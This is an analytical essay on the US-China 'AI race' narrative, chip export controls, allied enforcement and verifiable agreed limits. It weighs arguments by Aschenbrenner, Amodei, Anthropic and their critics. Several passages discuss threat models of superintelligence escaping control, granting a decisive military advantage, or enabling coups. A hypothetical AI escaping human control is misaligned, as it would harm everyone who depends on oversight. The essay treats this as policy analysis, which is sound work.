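# The AI race narrative, export-control coalitions and agreed limits on AI

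## The claim and the background it needs

Many American officials, executives and analysts describe the development of artificial intelligence (AI) as a race between the United States and China, with a single winner and a prize worth great risks. This account, the race narrative, bears on two kinds of policy. The United States uses export controls, rules that forbid sales abroad or require a license for them, to try to keep China from getting the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It could also use diplomacy to seek mutual restraint, meaning limits on AI that each country accepts on condition that the other does too. A common worry is that the race narrative helps sustain the controls and, in doing so, makes agreed limits unattainable.

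In early December 2026 both policies were under way. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, Faisal (2026) reports that the bills would stop Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, from selling its Blackwell-class processors to China for at least 18 months. Two weeks earlier, in Shenzhen, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In September the two governments had agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a channel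 for communicating about AI incidents, according to *Urgent* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, Xinhua.

The worry combines two claims, and the events of late 2026 bear on them differently. The two presidents reached an agreement even though the race narrative was everywhere in Washington, which at first looks like a counterexample.

### Two propositions

**A.** Governments and firms keep up costly export controls against China because they believe they are in a race they must not lose. Without that belief, they would let the controls weaken.

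**B.** The same belief prevents agreed limits. While governments think they are in such a contest, they will not restrict their own AI in exchange for restrictions on the rival's.

A is about what enforcement needs, and B is about what the belief rules out. Put end to end, they yield a hard conclusion. If enforcement needs the belief, and the belief rules out agreed limits, then no government can have enforcement and agreed limits at once. It has to pick. The conclusion depends on both links, though, and there are four possible cases:

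| | B is true | B is false |
|---|---|---|
| **A is true** | Forced choice: keeping the race narrative costs the agreement, and dropping it costs the controls | A government can keep the race narrative, enforce the controls and negotiate |
| **A is false** | A government can drop the race narrative, enforce on other grounds and negotiate | The race narrative decides neither matter |

Neither A nor B implies the other, because they concern different people making different decisions. A is about those who bear the burden of the controls: the legislators who vote for them, the allied governments that copy them and the companies that turn away customers. B is about the leaders who would have to accept a limit on their own country's AI and defend it at home.

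Some people in Washington hold one attitude without the other. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on Scott's committee, backs all three chip bills. Yet her opening remarks on 3 December, in Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026), called for reining in the "unlimited development" of AI and justified controls as a way to keep American technology from the Chinese military. A person can support enforcement out of such ordinary military caution without believing in a race at all. Bessent is an example of the opposite case. In September the Treasury secretary warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, as Gonzalez (2026) reported in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*, but two months later he was promoting the dialogue with Beijing.

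Two politicians show only that the attitudes are separable, not whether enough legislators would vote as Warren does if nobody talked of a race. The timing of the bills makes that harder to judge. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) attributes their revival to the Nvidia scandal. A scandal could change legislators' votes whatever they thought about a race, although this one probably changed more votes because legislators already saw China as the opponent.

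Both propositions can also be true to different degrees. The belief might be one of several supports for the controls, and it might block some limits but not others. At the White House meeting in September, for example, Trump agreed to the alert system for AI incidents but was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The most important version of B is therefore about limits that would set a country back in the race.

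### Three things called a race

In terms of behaviour, two countries are racing if each tries to reach some goal first and works faster because the other is working towards it. The goal American writers usually have in mind is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable people, or superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person or human organisation. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" more loosely, as its name for AI in general.) A rough test of whether a rival is setting a country's pace is whether the country would ease off if it saw the rival slow down. If it would carry on exactly as before, it has its own reasons for hurrying, and "race" is a misleading word.

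The race narrative is the public account of that behaviour, and it can be accurate or not. Scott gave a pure version when opening the hearing, saying "there will be a winner in the race to control machine intelligence" and adding that losing was not an option. People may act on a false account or ignore a true one. A country may also say it is racing a rival that is in fact pursuing something else. Both A and B concern belief in the narrative, so a finding about Chinese laboratories or spending cannot by itself settle either. Such a finding does bear on whether the narrative is worth keeping, since a government that is badly harmed by acting on a false belief has made a mistake even if the belief helped to pass laws.

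Some of the rivalry in AI is ordinary commercial competition. Nvidia competes with Huawei to sell chips, and OpenAI competes with Anthropic to sell access to models. Companies in such markets gain and lose share for decades without anyone winning for good. They can also compete under common rules, as airlines do under common safety standards, so this kind of rivalry doesn't in principle prevent agreed limits.

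Speakers often shift between these senses. The written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), which Huang submitted to the committee, moves from "the global AI competition" to "the AI race" within a few lines. Its first principle for winning the race is that the world should build its AI infrastructure on American technology. Huang heads a chip company, so this is also a sales goal for him. Scott, at the same hearing, agreed that America must win but had a different idea of winning, and insisted that the race is "not simply about market share".

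The same ambiguity affects evidence about China. Bessent said in November that Chinese buyers had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best that the United States will license for sale to them, because they are trying to build up their own chip industry. A government would do that if it were bent on overtaking the United States, but also if it merely feared being cut off or wanted to give its own manufacturers a protected market.

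### Why denial needs a coalition

Chips matter so much in this dispute because they provide compute, the processing power developers use to train and run AI models. Algorithms spread through papers and people who change jobs, but chips are physical objects that very few companies can make, and no single country contains all of those companies.

Nvidia designs its processors in the United States, and TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them. TSMC depends on foreign machines. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuit patterns on silicon wafers, while Tokyo Electron in Japan and several American firms make equipment for other steps. Each processor also needs fast memory mounted beside it, or it would spend much of its time waiting for data. That memory comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, with Micron in the United States as the third supplier.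 The finished chips go into data centres, which can be built in almost any country with enough electricity.

Every one of these suppliers loses money by enforcing the export controls. ASML has told investors that China will provide about 20 per cent of its revenue this year, and Nvidia took in $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips alone, according to Faisal. TSMC forgoes orders from Chinese chip designers, including Huawei, once one of its largest customers. Tokyo Electron risks losing sales in China, its biggest market in 2024. The two South Korean memory makers give up sales to Chinese designers of AI chips, and both own factories in China that Beijing could put pressure on in retaliation.

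If denial slows China's AI, it benefits every country that fears that AI, including those that kept selling to China. But the firm that refused an order bears the loss, which grows if a competitor fills the order. So each member of a denial coalition, the group of governments and firms that together keep the technology from a rival, would prefer to keep selling while the others enforce the controls. Proposition A amounts to the claim that belief in a race overcomes this temptation.

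The damage one defector can do depends on where it sits in the supply chain. China needs design, machines, fabrication and memory together, so withholding any one of them hurts. ASML alone sells the most advanced type of lithography machine, so a firm Dutch refusal can block that route whatever Japan does. Where several companies make the same thing, all of them have to refuse, since the buyer needs only one seller. Anyone who sells China finished chips bypasses the whole chain, because a Chinese developer with enough American processors doesn't need a lithography machine.

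The clearest example is the United States itself. Its licensing rule for the H200 capped shipments to China at half of each chip's American sales. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calculates that even this cap would let China acquire nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips, about twice what Chinese factories were likely to produce in 2026. Permitted sales by one country could have roughly tripled China's supply for the year, while the Dutch and the Japanese kept turning away Chinese customers for chipmaking machines. That figure is a maximum, and China ordered few of the chips before Nvidia stopped selling them. But an ally asked to give up a fifth of a national champion's revenue may reasonably care how much the American rule allowed.

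Chinese developers can get access to advanced chips without any government's consent. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told the senators that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Scott cited reports that Chinese developers also rent advanced American chips by remote access in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, in which case no chip crosses the Chinese border. The coalition therefore has to include countries that make no chips but host the data centres or the middlemen. The claim that "one defector undoes everything" is true only of large suppliers such as TSMC or Nvidia, because a small reseller can only weaken the controls. The bills' drafters plainly saw that American law is not enough. One of the three bills, the MATCH Act, would restrict sales and servicing of ASML's and Tokyo Electron's equipment and give partner countries 150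 days to align their own controls.

### What an agreed limit would restrict

Two governments could agree to limit AI in several ways. They could cap the compute used to train any one model, on the theory that more compute generally yields a more capable and more dangerous system. They could forbid a model's release until it passes set tests, such as whether it helps people make biological weapons. They could limit how much AI research developers hand over to AI systems. Or they could restrict only how models are used, for example by banning their use to launch an attack without a human decision.

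Whatever the limit, each party has to wonder whether the other is keeping it. Suppose two governments would both rather hold back together than have neither do so. Each may still fear even more that it will hold back while its rival secretly carries on. A government that believes the race has only one winner would see that as defeat. An honest government with this fear will refuse a limit it would gladly have kept, unless it can detect cheating early enough to respond. Verification, the means by which each party checks that the others comply, would let it agree.

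Limits on AI are hard to verify. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but from the air a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one answering customers' questions, and a finished model is a file that someone can copy in secret. Chips are the easiest ingredient to count, so verification proposals usually start with them. Export controls and agreed limits therefore both focus on the same hardware.

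By this standard the agreements of 2026 are modest. The new dialogue is for sharing methods of testing models and alerting the other side to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That may be useful, but it restricts nothing. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions does restrict a use of AI, but Bessent described no way of checking it and said that it had "nothing to do with competition". A government that fears losing a race can easily accept such a pledge, because the pledge does not slow it down. The understanding refutes the crudest form of B, on which rivals who believe in a race can agree on nothing. It does not show whether they could agree to a verified limit that would make one of them lose its lead.

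### Four positions

One group wants to win by denying China chips, and would tighten export controls until China cannot keep up. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, argue that Washington cannot claim to want victory while protecting loopholes for China to exploit. A second group, including Huang, wants to win by selling, because it thinks America leads when the rest of the world builds its AI on American technology. Critics of the race narrative say it helps create the contest it describes, and that governments should stop using it. A fourth group would deny China the chips while bargaining with it over limits on AI, which can work only if B is false or much weaker than it sounds.

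## The case for winning the race, by denial or by selling

The argument for keeping chips from China is older than most politicians' interest in AGI. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a 15-member panel created by Congress and chaired by former Google head Eric Schmidt, delivered its final report. In the *Final Report Executive Summary* (2021) the commissioners called AI "world altering". According to VentureBeat, they saw a threat to America's technological dominance for the first time since the Second World War. They wanted the country to stay "two generations ahead" of China in making semiconductors. But Jodi Xu Klein, reporting for the South China Morning Post, quoted their view that the United States could compete without "severing all technology commerce".

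That is a case for staying ahead in a long rivalry, and it would hold even if nobody ever built AGI. Other writers then gave the rivalry a finish line. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, did so in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays from June 2024 whose chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* deals with China. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a similar strategy that October in *Machines of Loving Grace* and has defended it several times since. In November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. Put together, their argument has four premises:

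1. AGI will probably arrive within a few years.
2. Whoever has it first may gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival.
3. Chips are the ingredient that the United States and its allies can most easily keep from China.
4. A lead gives its holder time to make AI safe, and strength to bargain with.

### A short contest for a decisive prize

Aschenbrenner expected AGI in about 2027. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything in 2026 or 2027. The date matters to the policy because Amodei concedes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that denial can slow China for only a few years. After that, China will build its own chips. If AGI comes in 2028, the controls will still be slowing China when it arrives. If it comes in 2040, the allies will have given up many years of sales and will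 face a China with a mature chip industry anyway. Amodei says he would refuse to sell even then, since China means to build its own chips whatever America does and imports would only help it in the meantime. His argument is a better reason to think selling gains little than to think denial wins anything.

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate how decisive a lead in AI could be. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the American-led coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced and won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 troops and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would compress a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could create a similar gap. He expects the advantage to hold even against nuclear weapons, because the leader's sensors and tiny drones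 could find and disable a rival's submarines and missile launchers. Amodei is less certain that nuclear deterrence would fail, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on it.

The analogy depends heavily on the length of the lead. Compressing a century of progress into a decade is a tenfold speed-up, so a two-year lead would be worth about 20 years of ordinary progress. A two-month lead would be worth less than two years, and a two-year gap in equipment does not make an army collapse in 100 hours. Aschenbrenner answers that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better AI systems, even a few months might separate roughly human-level AI from something far beyond it. The leader could then shut down a rival's forces by hacking, before building any new conventional weapons.

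Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that any single step in capability would do this. If AI progress came in numbered levels, level 30 might dominate level 15 without dominating level 29. They also cite historical work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe suggesting that countries are slow to turn general-purpose technologies into military power. An army needs its most important weapons in large numbers, and the robotics needed to build them has advanced more slowly than software. So the second premise applies only to big leads, and whoever is behind has ways to keep a lead small.

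Aschenbrenner and Amodei are on the same side, but they disagree about how much chips matter. Amodei calls chips and the tools to make them the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI. In 2025 he estimated that AGI would take millions of chips, and that smugglers could hide a billion dollars' worth of trade but hardly a hundred billion. Aschenbrenner also praised the controls, but he thought Chinese factories could already make adequate chips at perhaps two or three times the American cost. He expected the largest data centres to run short of electricity before chips, and China had built about as much new generating capacity in a decade as the whole United States has. He worried most about theft. If spies could steal a laboratory's algorithms or finished model, the chips would hardly matter, so his version of denial begins with securing the American laboratories.

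A more recent restatement, *2028* (2026), comes from Amodei's company, Anthropic, and sides with him. It cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Yet Anthropic puts the best American models "several months" or more ahead of the best Chinese ones. It attributes the small size of this lead to smuggled chips, rented data centres abroad and distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a better one. Anthropic thinks closing those routes could extend the lead to 12 to 24 months. The third premise is therefore more demanding than it looks, because the allies have to stop China from using chips and models anywhere in the world, as well as from buying them.

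A lead is supposed to give the leader time to be careful. Aschenbrenner imagines the leader stopping for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to check that its systems are under control. He argues that a country two years ahead could do this but a country two months ahead could not. He speaks of being able to "cash in" part of the lead, and Amodei describes a buffer that democracies can "spend".

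An American lead is also supposed to make diplomacy possible. Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty between near-equals "fanciful". He argues that governments that took superintelligence seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling months behind might mean falling behind for good, so each would be tempted to break the treaty. The nuclear agreements of the 1980s, by contrast, left both superpowers with thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building a few more gained little. He would instead wait until America is clearly going to win, then offer China non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for rules on safety and proliferation.

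This is proposition B, the claim that belief in a race prevents agreed limits, but applied only until the race is won. After that, limits become possible on the winner's terms. Anthropic holds a softer version, supporting safety talks now but expecting them to go best when the American lead is large. Amodei is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, but makes one exception. He thinks rivals might jointly restrain the use of AI for biological weapons, because dictators don't want bioterrorism either.

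### Why an ally would keep giving up sales

None of these writers spends long on why a Dutch or South Korean government should turn away customers year after year. The reason they most often imply is fear. If, as Aschenbrenner writes, "the free world's very survival will be at stake", then a fifth of ASML's revenue is worth giving up. Amodei likens selling chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the casings. The comparison treats chips as weapons rather than ordinary goods. Nobody counts the missiles a country declines to sell to its enemies as lost exports, and a legislator who thinks of chips the same way will give little weight to Nvidia's quarterly results.

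It also helps that Amodei's critical period lasts only a few years, because a minister can then tell a company that the sacrifice is temporary. But if 2028 passes and China hasn't conquered anyone, the minister will have a harder time persuading the company in 2029. Anthropic now avoids this problem by describing a lasting contest for advantage. It warns that the word "race" can give a "false impression that there is a finish line", although a few paragraphs later it calls the contest "a race for compute". The new description may well be more accurate, but it gives allies no end date for their losses.

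Fear of China is also a weaker motive for complying with export controls when a government's firms have foreign competitors. Even a very frightened government may want controls in general without having a reason to comply itself, unless it has some assurance that other governments will comply too or receives some reward for doing so.

*Machines of Loving Grace* sets out Amodei's original strategy, an entente in which a coalition of democracies seeks "a clear advantage (even just a temporary one)" in powerful AI. The physicist Max Tegmark quotes those words in *The Hopium Wars* in order to reject them. The coalition would secure its own supply chain, keep chips from its adversaries and use AI for military superiority. It would also reward a growing group of countries for their support by offering them the benefits of AI. Aschenbrenner's model is nuclear non-proliferation, in which governments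 got help with peaceful nuclear technology if they gave up nuclear weapons. In *2028*, the strategy has become a virtuous circle in which "the lead strengthens the coalition, the coalition strengthens the lead".

If governments would enforce the controls mainly for the reward of access to the best models, proposition A is weaker than it sounds, because they could do so without being much afraid of China. But for this to work, America has to be willing to withhold that access from governments that cheat, and American companies want to sell to everybody.

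The threat also has to be shared, but an ally that helps America win will then live in a world that America dominates. Amodei ranks democracies with advanced AI second on his list of governments and companies that might abuse it, after the Chinese Communist Party. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a system strong enough to overpower every foreign army would also give the few people who controlled it a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, and would make a coup much easier. A Dutch minister who took that risk seriously would be less keen to subsidise an American victory.

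Amodei admitted in January 2026 that American politicians had largely rejected both the chip controls and the regulation he wanted. He blamed the money, "literally trillions of dollars per year". This doesn't refute Proposition A, which holds only that the controls need the belief, not that the belief is enough. But the officials who rejected his controls talked about winning the race as much as he did.

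### Winning by selling

Those officials defined victory differently. *Winning the Race*, the AI action plan that the White House published in July 2025, ties success to having the largest AI ecosystem, on the theory that whoever has it sets the world's standards. David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser, signed the plan with two colleagues. He has measured success by market share, saying that America has won if most of the world runs on American chips and models, and lost if it runs on Huawei's chips and Chinese models.

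The argument for selling is that developers who learn to program Nvidia's chips write code that works best on those chips, so their employers keep buying them. The sales pay for the next generation of chips, and a country that has built its data centres with American equipment finds it expensive to switch. Denying China the chips breaks this cycle there and gives Huawei a large home market with no foreign competitor. Huawei can use the revenue to improve its products and then sell them elsewhere. Huang made this argument in Taipei in May 2025, when he called the export controls a failure and said they had sped up his Chinese rivals' progress.

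"Selling" covers both exporting American AI to friendly countries and selling to buyers in China, but only the sales to China are in dispute. Hardly anyone who favours denial objects to exports to friendly countries, and Anthropic lists them among its own recommendations. The action plan also called for stricter enforcement of the chip controls and for pressure on allies that fill orders American firms have refused.

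Amodei replies that nobody can get China "addicted" to American chips. Anthropic adds that Beijing launched its main chip programmes, including Made in China 2025, years before the controls. This is a good argument against the idea that sales would persuade China to give up making its own chips, but an old programme can still speed up under pressure. The figures on Huawei do not settle the question either. If Nvidia doubled its output, Huawei's share would fall from 4 to 2 per cent even if Huawei made as many chips as before. The share is the right measure for judging who will train the strongest model, but judging whether Huawei will soon have chips to export requires the number it makes.

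In its more interesting reply, Anthropic accepts Sacks's measure of success. In the worse of its two scenarios for 2028, Chinese companies build data centres across the developing world with older Chinese chips. They can spare those chips because American ones, some bought under licence and some smuggled, are meeting demand in China. Sales to China would then reduce America's market share in third countries. The scenario is hypothetical, and it assumes that Chinese buyers would take American chips in large quantities, which they had not done by late 2026.

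Much of the disagreement stems from different expectations about how long the contest will last. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market in 2035 hardly matters to someone who expects AGI in 2028, but someone who expects decades of commercial rivalry will see giving Huawei a protected home market as a serious mistake. Anthropic's position is slightly awkward because it wants the urgency of a short contest but describes one with no end.

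### One story, two chip policies

A president can thus use the race narrative to justify either approving or forbidding chip sales to China. That doesn't contradict proposition A, but it makes A much less useful as advice. Someone who sustains the narrative to preserve export controls may get a push to sell chips instead. If the narrative faded, Nvidia and Amodei would both lose their best patriotic arguments.

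The case for denial requires believing only that advanced chips will soon give China dangerous military power and that withholding them works. Neither belief requires a single winner. Elizabeth Warren defends the controls on these grounds, and the commissioners of 2021 came close to doing so. Katzke and Futerman drew a similar distinction in 2024, when they judged that most American policymakers wanted a general technological advantage over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence.

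So A is more plausible with "threat" in place of "race". The change matters because a threat can be moderate. A government that fears better Chinese missiles might keep up controls for years and still sign an agreement on AI. It might not sign if it feared permanent subjugation. The stronger fear could help the coalition by justifying heavier losses, but whether the controls need a fear that strong depends on how much revenue the allies are giving up and for how long.

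### Would anyone spend the lead on safety?

An example from Katzke and Futerman shows why the buffer argument appeals to people who worry about safety. Suppose American leaders think there is a 10 per cent chance that a superintelligence they build will escape control. If they hold back, they think there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which they regard as just as bad as losing control of their own. A government that cares only about survival will then build the superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman use this to explain why a state might knowingly endanger humanity, but the example also supports denial, because waiting becomes the safer choice if chip controls cut China's chance from 20 per cent to 5.

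It is less clear that the leaders would wait. Amodei hopes that a temporary lead can become a durable one, because AI systems will help to build better AI systems. If so, the early months are the most valuable, and a country that pauses loses both that time and some of the growth of its lead. The more one believes in a decisive strategic advantage, the more a country would lose by pausing. This premise of the denial case therefore makes it harder to expect the caution that the case promises.

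American companies are also racing one another. Even if China were five years behind, OpenAI would be no further ahead of Anthropic. Amodei recognizes this and proposes a common legal framework to govern the race inside the democracies. That is sensible, but it means chip controls improve safety only if legislators also pass rules that make companies use the extra time for safety work. Companies can oppose such rules by citing China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI has argued against certain regulations by saying they would hurt America in the race.

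Racing also limits what safety researchers can achieve. Advocates of speed argue, fairly, that researchers learn most about controlling advanced AI by studying advanced AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum grant this, but point out that if development runs twice as fast, researchers have half as long with each generation of models and so make less progress at every level of capability. Much safety research consists of tests that show when a model is dangerous, and these are of little use if the race keeps the developer from stopping. Other safeguards, such as laws and agreements to prevent a war, depend on legislatures and diplomats, who don't work faster when AI development speeds up.

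A longer lead probably does make caution more likely. Anthropic is right that companies and governments in a neck-and-neck race would feel more pressure to skip precautions. But the lead only makes caution affordable, and the strongest advocates of denial have also given leaders a reason to prefer a bigger lead. (Amodei himself has since called for a slower pace.)

### Would China wait?

The plan also needs China to sit still while America pulls away. Katzke and Futerman attack it here by accepting its assumptions. If superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive military advantage, then an American project to build it threatens China's survival, and a state that puts survival first may attack the data centres before the project is finished. It could use cyberattacks, or conventional missiles, in the hope of keeping the war limited. They see only three ways in which America could avoid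 this danger:

- China doesn't grasp what superintelligence would mean. But then it isn't racing, and America has little reason to race either.
- America hides how far it has got. That is hard to do with enormous data centres, and spies got secrets out of even the original Manhattan Project.
- China thinks it has a good chance of winning. But then the race is close, and the buffer that was supposed to pay for safety has gone.

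Spying makes the dilemma worse. If China can steal American models, America's lead shrinks. If America stops the theft, China loses its peaceful way of keeping up and is more tempted to use force. The measures Aschenbrenner recommends to protect the lead could therefore provoke an attack.

This is the most serious objection to the denial case, though the three-way choice is too simple. Governments are usually somewhere between ignorant of a danger and convinced of it. Chinese leaders might think there is a one-in-four chance that superintelligence would be decisive. That could be enough for them to fund a large programme and some espionage, but nowhere near enough for them to risk nuclear war with the United States. They might also expect to catch up later, as the Soviet Union did after 1945. An attack becomes likely only if they are nearly sure both that superintelligence would be decisive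 and that they are about to lose the race. If the race is as short as Aschenbrenner expects, they may not become that sure in time.

Aschenbrenner acknowledges that everyone will have a strong incentive to disable enemy data centres before the leader pulls away, and he wants to offer China a deal partly to prevent desperate attacks. But he would make the offer once American victory was clear, when China would have most to fear. America would promise not to interfere, yet by his own account it would soon be strong enough to break that promise without consequences. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that this inability to commit credibly in advance is what makes preventive war plausible. If the offer came earlier, China would still have some power to hold America to it, but Aschenbrenner thinks an earlier agreement would be unstable.

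Taiwan adds to the danger because TSMC makes nearly all the best chips there. Aschenbrenner compares this to a Cold War in which most of the world's uranium lay in Berlin. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise argues that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in war.

Advocates of racing can still reply that all this is regrettable but unavoidable, because whatever China does, America is better off racing. Game theorists call such a situation a prisoner's dilemma. Both sets of critics deny that it is one. They assign payoffs to a country according to what it and its rival do, with higher numbers better:

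| Outcome for one country | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum: the racers' view | Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum: after their objections | Katzke and Futerman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| It races, the rival holds back | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back, the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the racers' view, racing is better whatever the rival does. Its payoff is 4, against 3 for restraint, if the rival holds back, and 2 against 0 if the rival races. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a mutual race because of its dangers, and the value of racing alone because a decisive advantage may never come. But with their revised numbers, racing ties with restraint if the rival holds back and is still better if the rival races, so a government with any doubt that its rival will hold back should race. They accept that their numbers favour racing against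 a rival that races, and turn to deterrence, verification and enforcement as ways to change what the rival does. They also mention that human extinction might be worse than an adversary's victory, but don't include this in their numbers. If a mutual race were worse than losing, holding back would be better even against a rival that raced.

Under Katzke and Futerman's numbers, the race is a trust dilemma, in which each country wants to hold back as long as the other does. If *p* is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), which is 1 + *p*. Restraint is better whenever *p* is more than one in nine. This is why they think verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But the threshold is low only because of the 10, which they chose to illustrate their view that racing is disastrous. They also assume that both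 governments see the same payoffs. If American leaders believed the racers' column and Chinese leaders believed Katzke and Futerman's, the United States would always see racing as the better choice, and China would hold back only if it trusted the United States to hold back anyway.

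## The case that talk of a race brings the race about

In the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, each government will hold back as long as it expects the other to. Chinese leaders have to judge whether the United States will hold back from what they can observe, including American officials' announcements that the United States is in a race. Critics of the race narrative think such announcements could help start a race that might otherwise not happen.

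Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), two Cambridge researchers, made an early version of the case in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They assessed the dangers of talking about a race separately from the dangers of running one. The distinction matters because countries that only talk about a race could stop doing so, whereas countries that are really racing need an agreement they can check. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh noted that the rhetoric also reflected real changes in strategy, including China's announcement of ambitious national goals for AI.

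Later critics went further and questioned whether the United States and China were racing at all. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh now called the narrative a fiction "in significant regards" (quoted at length in Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He argued that a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, and that the people promoting this one were nearly all in the West. In his view, the race to AGI that did exist was mostly between American companies. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, object instead to the metaphor, because they see an ongoing competition between the two countries with no finish line. In October 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warned that Washington might goad Beijing into a contest it had not yet joined.

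In 2018 the claim was that loose talk of a race could make a real competition more reckless, but now it is that such talk could create a race to superintelligence where none exists. The newer claim is more alarming but easier to refute, since it is false if China is already racing.

### From boast to race

Suppose an American president declares that his country is in a race for global dominance in AI, as the first line of the 2025 action plan does. He may intend to build a system that could disarm China, or he may want to please voters and get a budget through Congress. Chinese planners can't see into American laboratories well enough to be sure which. Preparing for a threat that isn't there would waste money, but ignoring a real one could mean losing everything, so they pay for bigger training runs, stockpile chips and keep more of their research secret. American officials, who thought of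 their own announcement as defensive, take these preparations as proof that China was racing all along and ask Congress for more money.

Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. The steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe and provoke a similar response. This can happen even when both governments want only to be safe. The dilemma is worst when states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, and when moving first brings a large advantage.

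AI does badly on the first count. A data centre used to design drugs can also be used to design weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that measurements of what it can do are often wrong, so two governments may reach quite different views of who is ahead. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022) cites the AI expert Missy Cummings, who points out that a country can fake an advance in AI fairly easily, and that its rivals may then spend heavily trying to match something that never worked.

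Arbel and Tokson call the race metaphor a possible "hyperstition", a belief that makes itself true through the actions it inspires. They argue that it creates a security dilemma that sustains itself because each round of investment is new evidence that the contest is real and urgent.

Talk of a race also weakens the influence of people who urge caution. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives examples from China and the United States. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House published the action plan. A Chinese participant said that its opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. In Washington, conservatives accused Senator Bernie Sanders of "schmoozing" after he held a panel with two Chinese scientists and called for more international cooperation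 on AI regulation. The head of the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, said that lawmakers like Sanders were walking into a Chinese propaganda campaign.

The Shanghai remark is weak evidence about Chinese politics because it is one person's comment, and someone who wants guardrails has a motive to blame Washington for their absence. The pressure on Americans is easier to document because it is public. The following week, however, the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were considering official talks on AI.

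Timing is also a problem for the newer critics. American fears of losing an AI race to China go back to 2017, yet nine years later *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* still finds that China does not appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If talk creates races, the critics need to explain why it hasn't created this one. Perhaps the process is slow. Perhaps only talk of superintelligence is frightening enough, and such talk became common in Washington only after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Beijing may also discount American talk of a race because Washington's actions don't match it. The paper observes that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which suggests that the American government has not been racing consistently either.

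### What words add to deeds

Governments usually learn more from what a rival does than from what it says. Suppose, for illustration, that Chinese planners initially see a 30 per cent chance that the United States wants dominance rather than ordinary security. A country that wanted dominance would talk of a race nine times in ten, but one that wanted only security might still do so six times in ten, since its politicians have elections to win. A country that wanted dominance would also impose sweeping chip controls nine times in ten, compared with three times in ten for one that wanted only security.

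| What the planners observe | Their estimate that America wants dominance |
|---|---|
| Neither (starting point) | 30% |
| Race talk only | 39% |
| Chip controls only | 56% |
| Both | 66% |

With these invented numbers, an American government that dropped the race narrative but kept the controls would undo only 10 of the 36 points of added suspicion. I expect that controls also add more suspicion than the narrative in reality, because they cost the country that imposes them a lot of money, while speeches cost almost nothing.

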